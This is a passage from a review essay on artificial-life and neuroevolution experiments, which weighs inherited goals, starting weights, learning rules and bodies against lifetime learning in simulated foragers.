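If this is how it worked, learning acted as a timer. Some random learners would leave the circle on a useful course by chance, which would explain why blank slates did slightly better than nothing on map B. Evolution could then adjust the timing, since every newborn started in nearly the same place, facing the same way, and the food patch stayed put for all 100 generations. Le's pictures from map B fit this account. They show early agents missing the food, then most agents reaching it, and finally all of them. Le calls the outcome intelligent foraging, but an inherited route would look the same. Turning the newborns to face random directions would distinguish the two explanations.

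In another foraging simulation, learning acts more clearly as a timer. Robinson and Bullinaria's *Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures* used the same kind of inherited internal teacher in a world with seasons. Each 600-day year had plenty of food in summer and none in winter, so an agent had to bury food in summer to live through the year. Fitness was the number of days an agent survived, up to 5,000.

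When agents could sense the nearest food, the season and their own energy, learning brought no significant benefit. Networks with fixed weights evolved the right policy and followed it from birth. Robinson and Bullinaria then removed every sense except the position of the nearest food. A fixed network now received the same input whenever it stood on food, so it had to either bury the food every time or eat it every time. The fixed networks evolved to eat and survived for about 410 days. The learners survived for about 450 days because they were born burying food and switched to eating it later in life.

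Learning produced only that single switch until Robinson and Bullinaria let evolution set a separate learning rate for each weight. The agents then switched back and forth between burying and eating, and regularly reached the 5,000-day limit. Robinson and Bullinaria acknowledge that a fixed network with a built-in timer or oscillator would quite likely have done as well. In both worlds, learning had an advantage over evolution alone because it let a network without memory change its behaviour over time, which has little to do with finding out about food.

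### A teacher with random weights

The main objection to Le's comparison is that the blank-slate agents spent their lives learning to imitate a random network. The teaching module and the module that learns from it have the same structure, and Le drew their weights from the same distribution. The teaching module's responses were therefore no better, on average, than those the agent was born with, so even perfect learning would only replace one random set of responses with another.

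A rough calculation shows how rarely such a teacher would be useful. In the first study, an agent needs the right response to food on the left, food ahead and food on the right. If each response were an independent choice among three moves, one random teacher in 27 would have all of them right. The chance of finding at least one such teacher among 20 agents is

1 − (26/27)²⁰ ≈ 53 per cent.

A real network's responses are not independent, so the figures are only a guide. But they help explain why the best blank-slate agent in a generation could do fairly well while the average stayed low.

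AlphaGo Zero and the patch foragers also started from random weights, but they had a reward to learn from. A blank-slate agent in MiniWorld had no such reward, and its network kept no record of how much food it ate. Its failure therefore doesn't cast doubt on whether an agent can learn to forage from random weights when it is rewarded for eating.

The evolved learners received no signal from eating either, so all their information about what was worth doing came from selection. Their teachers were useful because, over the generations, agents with better teachers had eaten more and left more offspring. Le's results show that evolution can supply a goal to a learner that has none, but not whether it also improves a learner that already has one, which is what nativists and empiricists disagree about.

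### A two-by-two test

To separate the two contributions, an experimenter could vary the action weights and the teacher independently.

| | Evolved teacher | Random teacher |
|---|---|---|
| **Evolved action weights** | Le's evolved learners | Not run |
| **Random action weights** | Not run | Le's blank slates |

Let P(a, t) be the average amount of food that agents eat with action weights a and teacher t, each either evolved (E) or random (R). Le measured the difference between two opposite corners of the table, which is the sum of two effects:

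P(E, E) − P(R, R) = [P(E, E) − P(R, E)] + [P(R, E) − P(R, R)].

The first bracket measures how much inherited skill helps an agent with a good teacher, and the second measures how much a good teacher helps an agent without inherited skill. If the second bracket accounted for nearly all the advantage, a newborn forager would need to inherit only its goal and could learn the rest. A large first bracket would support the nativists. The remaining combination, P(E, R), would show whether a bad teacher ruins an agent born competent.

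The closest experiment to this one is in *Learning to Adapt to Changing Environments in Evolving Neural Networks* (Nolfi and Parisi, 1996), which studied networks that learn during life in a varying environment. Nolfi and Floreano describe the robots and the controls. A small wheeled robot had to find a target two centimetres across in an arena of 60 by 20 centimetres. It could not sense the target, so it had to cover as much ground as possible. The arena's walls were either dark or bright. Bright walls set off the robot's sensors from 6 centimetres away and dark walls from 1 centimetre, so the best way to explore depended on the walls. As in MiniWorld, each robot inherited action weights that learning could change and teaching weights that learning could not change.

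Robots that evolved with learning explored better than robots that evolved without it. The learning robots inherited both action weights and a teacher, and replacing either with a random version removed the benefit. With random action weights and the evolved teacher, performance stayed low for the robot's whole life, even though its outputs kept getting closer to the teacher's. With evolved action weights and a random teacher, learning destroyed whatever ability the robot had at birth.

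This result is weaker support for inherited skill than it first appears, because the learners were worse at birth than robots evolved without learning. The action weights they inherited were valuable mainly as a starting point for learning. The teacher's outputs were not a good policy either, since performance fell significantly when the robots acted directly on them. The evolved teacher seems to have worked by pushing a particular set of starting weights in a helpful direction. If MiniWorld's evolved teachers worked the same way, it would be too simple to say that the teachers contained the goal and the action weights contained the skill.

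This also reveals a weakness in the two-by-two test. The evolved teacher had only worked with evolved action weights, so it may have failed with random ones because the two did not match. A fairer test would evolve a separate population for each of the four combinations. In the population with random action weights and inherited teachers, for example, selection would favour teachers that could train random weights. Some evidence suggests this would succeed. Nolfi and Floreano describe other robots that received random weights at birth, inherited only their learning rules, and learned to steer round obstacles within seconds.

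The test also needs a third column, in which agents learn from a designer-supplied reward for eating. Comparing evolved with random action weights in that column would answer the question MiniWorld leaves open.

### Learning to predict food

An older experiment comes closer to an answer because even its agents with random weights had a reliable training signal. In *Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks* (1994), Stefano Nolfi, Jeffrey Elman and Domenico Parisi selected the simulated foragers mentioned earlier, which learn by prediction, for how much food they ate, but trained them to predict where the nearest food would appear after their next move.

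The first-generation agents had random weights, so they were blank slates with a proper target to learn from. Later generations predicted no better at birth, but they learned to predict better than the first generation did from the same experience. Evolution had produced this improvement even though nobody had selected the agents for prediction. One plausible reason is that hidden units that help an agent steer towards food also carry the information it needs to predict where the food will be.

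This is the clearest evidence from these foraging worlds that starting with evolved weights can improve a learner that already has a sound target. But the evidence is about prediction, and an animal that predicts accurately can still fail to find food. The animals received no reward for eating, so the experiment did not test whether evolved weights would help them learn to forage from such a reward.

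After the first few generations, animals that learned to predict also found more food as they learned. On average, they ate more than animals from a population that evolved without learning, but the best learners ate no more than the best non-learners. Carse and Oreland, in *A Note on Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks*, rebuilt the simulation and found the same pattern over 20 runs of 50 generations. They then took the best animal from each run, along with 2,000 mutated copies of it, and measured how much each ate in 5,000 moves with learning switched on or off.

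| Animals tested | Food eaten without learning | Food eaten with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Best animals evolved without learning | 674 | 242 |
| Their mutated copies | 351 | 192 |
| Best animals evolved with learning | 490 | 646 |
| Their mutated copies | 315 | 406 |

Animals whose ancestors had never learned collected almost two thirds less food when they were trained to predict. Training changed weights that their steering depended on, and their ancestors had not evolved to cope with such changes. Animals from the learning population were less capable at birth, collecting 490 items, but learning raised this to 646, close to the 674 collected by the best non-learners.

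Nolfi and his co-workers attribute this to selection, which favours starting weights from which getting better at prediction also improves foraging. The biggest challenge to this explanation came from Inman Harvey, who suspected that the effect had little to do with prediction. Selection in this simulation is so strong that the population consists of near-copies of one good animal, in which mutation has changed a few weights. Harvey argued that training such a network on almost any task tends to move its weights back past their good values for a while.

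Two results count against Harvey's explanation. In the table, mutated animals from the non-learning population ate less when they learned, whereas his argument predicts that they would recover. Carse and Oreland also had mutated animals from the learning population predict the angle to food anticlockwise, although their ancestors had always learned to predict it clockwise. Learning now reduced how much they ate, so its benefit depended on the task that earlier generations had learned.

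Carse and Oreland propose a third explanation for why learning raises the average but not the best score. The network's action outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the simulation rounds them to choose a move. Outputs of 0.49 and 0.51 therefore produce different moves, so a small mutation can turn a good forager into a bad one. Learning also shifts the weights slightly, so an animal whose outputs lie near 0.5 tends to get less food during its life and leave fewer offspring. The survivors' outputs lie further from 0.5, so mutation harms their offspring less.

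The measurements support this explanation. Parents ate equally well in both populations, and learning helped only their mutated children. The best animals that evolved with learning also kept their outputs further from the threshold. Carse and Oreland call the explanation tentative, and it depends on how their simulation turns outputs into moves. MiniWorld has a similar rule, in which the largest output decides the move. The same cause could therefore explain some of the evolved learners' higher average there, but not the higher scores of their best agents.

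### How much a newborn can sense

The 1994 animals sensed the distance and direction of the nearest food, wherever it was. A fixed network could use this to steer from birth, which may be why learning did not raise the best score. In MiniWorld, an agent can see only a wedge covering about 0.3 per cent of the world, and a newborn usually sees nothing. Robinson and Bullinaria found the same contrast within one world, where learning helped only after they removed most of the agents' senses.

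*Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents* (Charterton, Borg and Ekárt, September 2026) examines when foragers with very good senses evolve to use information about one another. Between 30 and 70 agents lived in a world of 800 by 600 pixels with 40 to 60 items of food and poison. Each agent could see items up to 250 pixels away in any direction, an area that covers about 41 per cent of the world when the agent is in the middle. Some agents received the position of the nearest item. Others received the position of a neighbour and the brightness of its beacon, which showed how much energy it had. A third group received both.

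The agents could not learn during their lifetimes. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT, which changes a network's layout as well as its weights, had up to 120 generations to produce an agent that ate at least 15 more pieces of food than poison. Charterton and colleagues ran it 20,000 times across the settings.

Agents did not need social information to succeed. A network with no hidden units was enough if it connected the position of the nearest item directly to movement, so that the agent moved towards the item. Such an agent eats poison as readily as food, but it gains more than it loses where food is more common. Among the successful runs in which agents sensed only items and themselves, 9 to 11 per cent succeeded in the first generation, before any selection. Agents with information only about their neighbours hardly ever succeeded, and 50 further runs of 1,000 generations produced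 no successes.

Those first-generation winners had random weights, and neither evolution nor learning had shaped them. The useful structure came from the designers, who gave the agents the coordinates of the nearest item as inputs and movement along the same axes as outputs. A few connections of the right sign were then enough to succeed, and in a group of 30 or more, at least one agent could easily have them by chance. Charterton and colleagues conclude that the world was too simple for their purpose and that lifetime learning would probably have made no difference.

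An evolved start can show its value only in a world where feeding is neither easy nor impossible for newborns. Selection can add little if a random newborn can already feed itself, and it has no successful foragers to favor if no newborn can reach food, as on map B without learning. Le's and Charterton's results depend partly on the sensors the designers chose, and they don't show how large the benefit would be with a different sensing range.

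### Rankings that depend on the network

The largest recent comparison is *Neuroevolution Arena*, from August 2026. Up to 10,000 cells, each with its own network, live on a 100-by-100 grid. They gain and lose energy through crowding, fighting, movement and reproduction, and do not search for items of food, so the task is more about survival in an ecology than foraging.

Each network has a first layer that processes sensory input and later layers that choose an action. In one population, evolution sets all the layers. In a second, evolution sets the first layer and reinforcement learning trains the rest. In a third, reinforcement learning trains all the layers. The researchers tested each method with a small network of about 12,500 weights and a larger one of about 41,300, running each combination three times for 50,000 generations.

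During training, the populations that learned did much better. With the small network, evolution alone reached a fitness of about 150,000, compared with 335,000 for the mixed method and 299,000 for learning throughout. The researchers then saved one of the best networks from each run, switched off learning and mutation, and let the networks' descendants compete for space in the same world. Evolution alone came first with the small network but last with the larger one, where learning throughout came first. Only 4 of the 15 pairings gave the same winner in all three sets of runs, so these rankings are uncertain.

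None of the three populations started blank, so the experiment cannot show how a blank-slate learner would have done. Even in the population where reinforcement learning trained every layer, cells reproduced under selection. Their offspring inherited the average of their parents' learned weights in every layer except the last, which started from random weights. This is close to Lamarckian inheritance. The researchers also report faults in the program, including one that could make it choose a cell's mate using out-of-date information.

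In MiniWorld, Le compared the three populations by what each ate in its own copy of the world, where an agent competed only with others of its own kind. The arena's results show that a population can score well among its own members and still lose to another population when they meet. Le's evolved learners had a large lead across 30 runs, which makes such a reversal unlikely on the harder maps. On map A, where evolution alone also produced capable foragers, putting the populations in one world would be a useful further test.

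## What evolution passes on: goals, weights, learning rules or bodies

In MiniWorld, the evolved learners inherited both the weights that chose their first moves and the internal teacher that later changed those weights. Much of the wider dispute is ambiguous because people who call something innate may mean an agent's goals, learning rule, body or starting weights. Hasson and colleagues accept that evolution shapes bodies and sense organs, and argue mainly against inborn knowledge of particular domains. Zador's examples of deer mice and newborn colts are evidence of inborn skill, which depends mostly on how the brain is wired at birth. A nativist and an empiricist can therefore agree about most of what an agent inherits and disagree only about its starting weights.

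| What the agent inherits | What the genome stores | Affects behaviour before any learning | Learning can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Weights of a network that scores situations, or the size of each reward | No | Not in most designs |
| Learning rule | The learning rate and the strength of each term in the weight update | No | Not in most designs |
| Body | Limbs, joints and sense organs | Yes | No |
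| Starting weights | A number for each connection, or a compact rule that generates them | Yes | Yes |

### Goals in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning

The classic experiment on inherited goals is Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning, which David Ackley and Michael Littman published in the early 1990s. As Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe it in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, agents lived on a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and at each step moved to one of the four neighbouring squares. Agents could reproduce if they ate enough and died if they ran out of energy or met a predator, with no fitness score calculated.

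Each agent had two networks. The evaluation network produced a single number for how good the agent's current situation was, and its weights stayed fixed for life. The action network chose the agent's moves, and learning changed its weights. The genome held the evaluation network's weights and the action network's starting weights. Offspring inherited a mutated copy of one parent's genome or a mixture of two parents' genomes, but nothing their parents had learned.

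At each step, the agent compared its new evaluation with the previous one:

r = E(now) − E(before).

Learning made the last move more likely in that situation if r was positive and less likely if r was negative. The action network had two outputs, each of which produced a 0 or a 1 with some probability, and the two digits together specified a direction. After an improvement, backpropagation trained the network towards the digits it had just produced, and after a setback, towards the opposite digits. Ackley and Littman called this method complementary reinforcement backpropagation.

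The original publication left out many settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and released the code. Their agents can see four squares in each direction. The input for plants to the north is 0.67 when the nearest one is three squares away and 0.83 when it is two squares away. If an agent's evaluation network has a positive weight on that input, a step north towards the plant raises the evaluation, and the agent learns to repeat it. If the weight is negative, the same step lowers the evaluation, and the agent learns just as readily to walk away from food.

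A workable goal also needs more than one part. A plant disappears when an agent eats it, so an evaluation network that rewarded only closeness to plants could penalize the agent for eating. The network has to reward stored energy as well.

### How long the populations survived

Ackley and Littman compared how long populations lasted before dying out. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest, followed closely by those that only learned. Those that only evolved died out much sooner. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also measured survival time, running 4,000 trials for each kind of population and stopping every trial at 2,000 steps. They also tested agents that used a short list of weighted if-then rules in place of each network.

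| Population | Mean survival in steps, neural networks | Mean survival in steps, rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | Not tested |

Agents that walked at random lasted 864 steps, slightly longer than the networks that evolved without learning. The trials may have been too short for selection to help, since Ackley and Littman followed some of their populations for more than three million steps.

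Learning from random weights worked much better here than in MiniWorld, although the blank-slate agents had random guidance in both worlds. The type of guidance may explain the difference. A MiniWorld teacher has to specify the right move for every sensor reading, while an evaluation network only has to score good situations above bad ones, and the agent learns by trial and error which moves lead to the good ones. A random network is more likely to rank situations roughly correctly than to specify all the right moves.

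Replacing the neural learners' networks with rule lists gained them 134 steps, more than twice the 61 they gained from adding evolution. Rule-based agents that learned but did not evolve even outlived neural agents that did both. A designer chose the form of the controller, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo conclude that such architectural bias is critical to performance. Their result supports Marcus's point that a system can owe much of its success to structure that nobody counts as innate.

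### What happened to the goals over many generations

Survival times cannot show how much the inherited goals contributed, because the evolved agents inherited both networks. Ackley and Littman got better evidence by tracking individual genes through long runs. Selection removes most mutations to a gene that agents depend on, so the gene stays similar across the population until agents no longer depend on it and mutations accumulate.

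In early generations, the genes that made agents value being near food varied little, while the genes for their inborn response to food varied more. Agents were evidently surviving by learning to approach food, and they needed the right goal to learn this. Later, the genes for the inborn response became uniform and the genes for valuing food began to vary. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a Baldwin effect, in which newborns came to approach food without learning to, so the goal mattered less. Mitchell and Forrest cautioned that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

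Ackley and Littman also described a consequence they called shielding. Once inborn behaviour is good enough, it protects a bad evaluation network from selection. A population can then carry goals that would mislead any agent that had to learn from them.

Inborn behaviour can shield a faulty evaluation network from selection only while learning is too weak to undo that behaviour. In Nolfi and Parisi's wheeled robots, a random teacher destroyed whatever ability a robot had at birth, so bad teachers could not have survived selection. Where shielding occurs, an agent's evaluation network is a poor guide to what its ancestors needed. For example, a forager that heads for food from birth might have a network that rates food as bad.

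### A reward that left out mating

Designers who supply the goal themselves can leave out something a population needs. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (2008), Griffioen, Smit and Eiben reported such a case. They placed 500 agents on a grid with 8,000 edible and 10,000 poisonous plants. Eating a poisonous plant took twice as much energy from an agent as eating an edible one supplied. Agents chose actions with a decision tree whose branches carried both inherited and learned preferences. Children received only the inherited ones.

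The researchers first rewarded each action according to the energy it gained or lost, which seems sensible for foraging but penalized mating, because each parent gave a third of its energy to the child. An agent with 90 units of energy would lose 30 by mating, far more than by almost any other action. Agents therefore learned not to mate, and after 15,000 time steps the population had almost died out. The agents' average age was 1,000 steps, and they mated only about once every 3,000 steps.

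Griffioen and colleagues then gave mating a fixed reward, regardless of how much energy it used. The population survived whether they set this reward at 0, 10,000 or 1,000,000. Zero was enough because every other action except eating used up energy and so had a negative reward.

Without learning, the population died out after about 1,000 steps. Agents could not mate until they were 1,000 steps old, and the oldest were 365 steps old at the start, so they had barely begun to breed. The result is therefore weak evidence about what evolution could have done with more time.

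The learners survived by often doing nothing, which saved energy, rather than by becoming good foragers. During the first 1,000 steps, they were no better at avoiding poison than the agents that only evolved. In a second world, where poison took away only as much energy as food supplied, evolution alone could sustain a population. There, the agents that only evolved improved faster over the generations at picking edible plants than the agents that also learned during life, and they stored more energy. Lifetime learning had kept poor foragers alive, which was another case of the hiding effect.

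The designers chose the mating reward in these experiments, so the results show that a population needs a suitable goal but not whether evolution would find one. Griffioen and colleagues suggest storing the reward in the genome. An agent born with an aversion to mating would leave few offspring, so selection should correct the mistake the designers made with their energy reward.

### Rewards that change over generations

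In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2024) let rewards change in a simulated ecosystem. Mobile creatures called Ents live in an area 20 metres square, where they eat plants, processed food and one another. Their reward has several components, each scaled by a coefficient.

Rewarding an Ent only for each surviving offspring might spare the designer from choosing those components, but Bailey argues that such a reward would come too rarely. The Ent would have to find food, grow and mate before it received any sign that it was behaving well. Rewards for smaller achievements come often enough to learn from, but the designer has to know which achievements will help, and that can change when the environment does.

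In Bailey's method, an Ent inherits its mother's reward coefficients and an expectation of how much reward each component will bring over time. When the Ent becomes a parent, it passes on both, adjusted in light of its own experience. Bailey tested the method by offering the population harmful and helpful options. Without anyone changing their rewards from outside, the Ents gave up a harmful behaviour that their reward had at first encouraged, did more of a beneficial one and responded appropriately to new kinds of item.

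This is the most direct evidence so far that a population can correct its own goals. But passing on adjusted coefficients is partly Lamarckian, so the result does not show that selection alone would have corrected the reward. The Ents also learn their behaviour collectively, so it is hard to tell how much of an individual's behaviour comes from the goals it was born with.

### Learning rules

An agent with a suitable goal still needs a rule for turning feedback into better weights. Researchers have long used evolution to find such rules. *The Evolution of Learning*, an early experiment by David Chalmers, encoded the learning mechanism of a single-layer network as a genome and selected mechanisms that worked on a range of tasks. One of the rules that evolved was the delta rule, a standard method that people had already devised. It changes each weight in proportion to the error and the input.

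*Network bottlenecks and task structure control the evolution of interpretable learning rules* (Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina, 2024) applied the idea to foraging. The agents' world contains about 100 items, each a mixture of ingredients. Every ingredient has a fixed value between −1 (poison) and 1 (food), and an item's value is the sum of its ingredients' values, weighted by the amount of each. An agent senses the ingredients of the nearest item but must learn their values by eating.

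A small sensory network multiplies the amounts x by weights W and produces an estimate y of the item's value. A separate motor network uses this estimate to decide where to go. Evolution sets the motor network's weights, and they stay fixed for life. When the agent eats, it receives the item's true value R, and the sensory weights change by

ΔW = η[R(θ₁xy + θ₂y + θ₃x + θ₄) + (θ₅xy + θ₆y + θ₇x + θ₈)].

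Only the terms in the first bracket depend on the reward. After each update, the network subtracts the average weight from every weight to keep their sum constant. The agent inherits the learning rate η and the eight values of θ. These nine numbers determine how the agent learns about every ingredient, but contain no information about any particular one.

Giannakakis and colleagues found that a learning rule and a motor network were very hard to evolve together from scratch, so they first gave newborn agents the correct ingredient values, then added more random noise to those values in each of five later stages. By the last stage, the values carried almost no information about the ingredients, and good performance depended mostly on the learning rule and the motor network.

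In fresh generations, the best agents reached a fitness above 250, compared with 383 for agents that were told the value of nearby food. Giannakakis and colleagues describe the learners as about as good as they could be, which is generous because they scored only about two thirds as high as the informed agents. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a learner has to eat some poison to find out which ingredients are harmful. An agent that eats too much poison early on runs out of energy, stops moving and ends with a fitness near zero.

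### How the network changed the rule

Twenty separate runs produced rules with no visible pattern in common, although they led to similar sensory weights. The researchers suspected that the sensory network was sending the motor network more detail than it needed. An agent needs only the sign of an item's value to decide whether to approach it, so the researchers reduced the estimate y to 1 or −1.

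The evolved rules still varied, but θ₃ was now consistently positive and close to its maximum of 1. That term changes each weight in proportion to Rx, the reward multiplied by the amount of the ingredient. A short calculation shows why it works. Let vᵢ be the true value of ingredient i. The amounts are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average of xᵢ² is 1/3 and the average of xᵢxⱼ for two different ingredients is 1/4. The values of all the ingredients add up to zero, so those of the others add up to −vᵢ. For an agent that eats indiscriminately, the average of Rxᵢ is

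vᵢ/3 − vᵢ/4 = vᵢ/12.

Each weight therefore moves, on average, in proportion to the true value of its ingredient. This term does not limit the weights' growth, which would matter if the motor network used the size of the estimate. But growth does not change the estimate's sign, so the simple rule suits the two-valued signal particularly well.

Restricting the signal to two values also improved performance. Over 100 new worlds for each run, the best agents averaged 287 with the two-valued signal and 137 with the graded one. When the researchers swapped sensory and motor networks between the best agents of different runs, fitness changed significantly for agents with graded signals but not for those with two-valued ones. The graded rules had apparently adapted to the motor network they evolved with, much as Nolfi and Parisi's teachers had adapted to particular starting weights.

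Other small changes, such as using a different activation function for a neuron or constraining the weights differently, also had large effects on which rules evolved. When Giannakakis and colleagues evolved rules for sensory networks without a moving agent, the result depended on what they assumed the network was for. How well an inherited rule works therefore depends on the network that uses it and the network's task.

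The designers supplied R, so these agents did not have to evolve a separate sense of what was good to eat. But the goal and the learning rule are still not clearly separate, because R can work as a reward only once selection has made the learning rule and the motor network agree. If θ₃ were −1, for example, the agent would learn to give poison a high score, and it would starve unless its motor network also steered it away from high scores.

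### Bodies

*Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, published in 2021 by Agrim Gupta and colleagues at Stanford, describes the best-known experiment on inherited bodies. In their method, Deep Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning, each new agent inherited only its body and started with a random controller. The experiment therefore separates the effect of the body from that of inherited skill more cleanly than most.

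A body consists of a spherical head and up to ten cylindrical limbs with motorised joints. Mutation can add or remove limbs, change their length or density, or alter how far and how strongly a joint moves. It always keeps the left and right sides symmetrical, which makes balancing easier. About 10¹⁸ bodies are possible within these limits.

Each run began with 576 random bodies. Each agent learned to control its body by reinforcement learning for 5 million steps, and its average reward near the end of training was its fitness. The program then repeatedly picked four agents at random and made a mutated copy of the fittest one's body. The child learned from scratch and joined the population, and the oldest member left. A run lasted about ten generations and trained 4,000 bodies, for a total of 20 billion steps. It took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

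The researchers evolved bodies in three environments. Agents crossed flat ground in the simplest and hills, steps and rubble in the second. In the third, they also had to push a box to a target. To test whether the bodies were useful for anything else, the researchers took the ten best from each environment, gave them new random controllers and trained them on eight other tasks, such as climbing a slope and moving a ball.

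Bodies from the box-pushing environment did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. The advantage of bodies from the two harder environments was larger after 1 million steps of training than after 5 million. The controllers started from random weights each time, so these differences came from the bodies.

### Whether the bodies learned faster

The main evidence for a Baldwin effect is that agents with later-evolved bodies learned faster. The researchers chose a performance level that a quarter of the first population had exceeded by the end of learning, and measured how long the best 100 agents took to reach it. Within ten generations the average time fell by half. In one lineage on flat ground, an eighth-generation agent finished learning with twice the performance of its first-generation ancestor, and it reached the ancestor's final level in a fifth of the time.

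Fitness depended only on performance at the end of learning, not on learning speed, so the researchers call the result a stronger form of the Baldwin effect. They attribute it to bodies that used less energy and were more stable without active control. Energy-efficient bodies both learned faster and performed better in the end, so selection for final performance also favoured fast learners.

A fixed standard has a weakness, however, because an agent can reach it sooner simply by having a higher final level. Suppose that performance after t steps is

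P(t) = M(1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where M is the level that a body can eventually reach and τ sets how slowly it approaches that level. Reaching a standard c then takes

t = −τ ln(1 − c/M).

If c is 90 per cent of the ancestor's M, the ancestor needs 2.3τ to reach c. A descendant with twice the M and the same τ needs only 0.6τ, about a quarter of the time. Real learning curves may have a different shape, but much of the measured speed-up could come from better bodies that raise the limit on performance, even if they approach that limit no faster than before.

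The fixed length of life may also have indirectly selected for speed. Under the same formula, if two bodies have the same M and learn for a time T, one with τ = T/2 reaches 86 per cent of its limit and one with τ = T reaches 63 per cent. The faster learner therefore has higher fitness, unless both have long since levelled off. This makes the faster learning less surprising, though still useful to the agent.

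A newborn in the last generation started with a random controller and had to learn to walk, just like one in the first. But it could learn more easily because it inherited a body that was easier to control. This fits the broad meaning of the Baldwin effect but is not genetic assimilation, because walking itself did not become innate.

In later work, bodies and controllers evolve together. In *Lamarck's Revenge*, Luo, Miras and colleagues compared simulated robots that inherited learned controllers with robots that did not. Bodies tended to evolve in ways that made good controllers easier to learn, and this Lamarckian inheritance strengthened the effect. Newborn robots also performed better because their inherited controllers matched their bodies better. An inherited controller is useful only if the child's body is similar enough to the parent's for the same commands to work, a problem random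 controllers avoid.

### How starting weights differ

Of the four, only starting weights can directly specify what a newborn does in each situation. A body makes some movements easy, and a goal or learning rule has no effect until the agent has experience to learn from. Starting weights are also the only inheritance that ordinary learning overwrites. An agent born turning towards food can lose this habit within its lifetime if its goal or learning rule is bad, while a good goal and learning rule can help it lose a harmful habit.

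Evolved starting weights can encode a finished behaviour, as in foragers that cannot learn, or give an agent a good starting point for learning, as in Nolfi and Parisi's robots. Testing agents at birth measures only the behaviour they already have.

### What an agent cannot learn for itself

Each kind of inheritance supplies something that an agent would have trouble getting from its own experience. Starting weights let it act sensibly before it has any experience. A good body can let it learn a skill that it couldn't learn with a worse one, and it cannot grow another leg by practising. An agent might improve its learning rule by practising on many tasks, but it would need an initial rule to do so.

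Goals are the clearest example of what evolution passes on. Suppose two otherwise identical agents learn in the same world with the same algorithm, but one is rewarded for gaining energy and the other for losing it. Both would steadily earn more reward, but the second would do so by getting better at starving. Measuring its progress by reward would not reveal the problem, because the reward itself is wrong.

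An agent can learn to value new things as a means to what it already wants. A forager rewarded for eating may come to value a particular tree because fruit often lies beneath it. The forager can learn from reward that the tree leads to food, but not that food should be rewarding. Bailey's Ents revise their rewards in response to experience, using an updating method that Bailey designed and that had to be in place before they could learn which rewards to change.

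Selection can correct goals because it does not depend on what the agents value. An agent that enjoys starving dies and cannot learn from its death, but its goals become rarer in the next generation. A designer can also correct goals by writing a good reward, as DeepMind did for Go. But when agents also have to breed, a designer can easily overlook something, as Griffioen and colleagues' first population shows.

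A goal can also take up very little of the genome. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's neural agents, the evaluation network has 28 weights and the action network has 56, and a single number was enough to make Griffioen's agents mate. Evolution could therefore contribute something essential even if agents learned nearly all their skills from scratch. But Ackley and Littman's long runs suggest that a lineage may lose a goal once the behaviour agents learned from it has become inborn. If the environment then changed and that behaviour stopped working, agents would have to learn a new one from a goal that selection had long stopped maintaining.

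## When inheriting a behaviour beats learning it

How often the world changes affects whether a lineage keeps its goals, and also largely determines whether a behaviour is worth inheriting at all. Biologists have long explained learning as an adaptation to changing environments, but in 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens argued that the timing of the change matters. Bergman and Feldman (1994) summarise his conclusion in *On the Evolution of Learning*: learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one.

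A forager's food may be red or green, with the other colour poisonous. If food has been red for thousands of generations, an agent born preferring red chooses correctly from its first meal, while one that has to learn the colour wastes time and eats some poison. If the colour of food changes at random from one meal to the next, learning doesn't help either, because the last meal gives no information about the next. Learning helps only between these extremes, when the colour differs from one generation to another but stays the same throughout a life.

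Stephens and Aimee Dunlap added a further condition in 2009, which is that the agent's experience must be a reliable guide to the best action. A short calculation shows how the two conditions interact. Suppose food is red in a share f of generations, and an agent's early experience points to the right colour with probability r. An agent that always prefers red is right with probability f, and one that follows its experience is right with probability r, so learning is better only if

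r > f.

Suppose food is red in 80 per cent of lives (f) and experience points to the right colour 70 per cent of the time (r). Out of 100 lives, food is red in 80, and experience wrongly points to green in 24 of those. Food is green in the other 20, and experience correctly points to green in 14 of those. When experience points to green, it is therefore wrong more often than right, and the agent does better to act on an inherited guess of red, even though its experience is informative. If r rises to 90 per cent, the numbers become 8 and 18, and the agent does better to follow its experience.

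### Feeders that could smell and see

In 1990, Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller simulated creatures whose only decision was whether to eat each item that came past. In every generation, food smelled sweet and poison smelled sour, but the creatures' sense of smell was sometimes wrong. They could see colour perfectly, but food was red in some creatures' worlds and green in others', so no inherited response to colour could be right everywhere.

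The creatures could evolve a fixed connection from smell to eating, and an adjustable connection from colour to eating that grew stronger when colour and eating occurred together. A creature with both would eat what smelled sweet, and this inherited response would gradually train it to eat whatever had the colour that usually went with a sweet smell.

Todd and Miller varied the accuracy of smell and found that learning evolved fastest at intermediate values. A creature could learn which colour marks food by taking the majority of its smell readings so far. This helps little when smell is close to chance, because the majority is often wrong, or when smell is almost perfect, because the creature can find food by smell alone.

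| Accuracy of smell | Right if it uses smell alone | Right about colour after 9 items |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 62% |
| 75% | 75% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% | Almost 100% |

The creature learns slowly when its sense of smell is poor, because smell is an unreliable signal to learn from. When its sense of smell is excellent, it hardly needs colour. In the middle row, smell is reliable enough to learn from and colour is still useful.

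Meeting Stephens's conditions does not guarantee that learning will evolve. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2019) used self-copying computer programs that could at first only reproduce. Each program had to follow a trail of nutrients, which also served as signs of the trail's direction. Its score rose with each new nutrient it reached and fell with each step off the trail. The programs evolved reflexes when the signs kept their meaning across generations. Learning could evolve when the meaning varied between generations but stayed constant for periods within a life.

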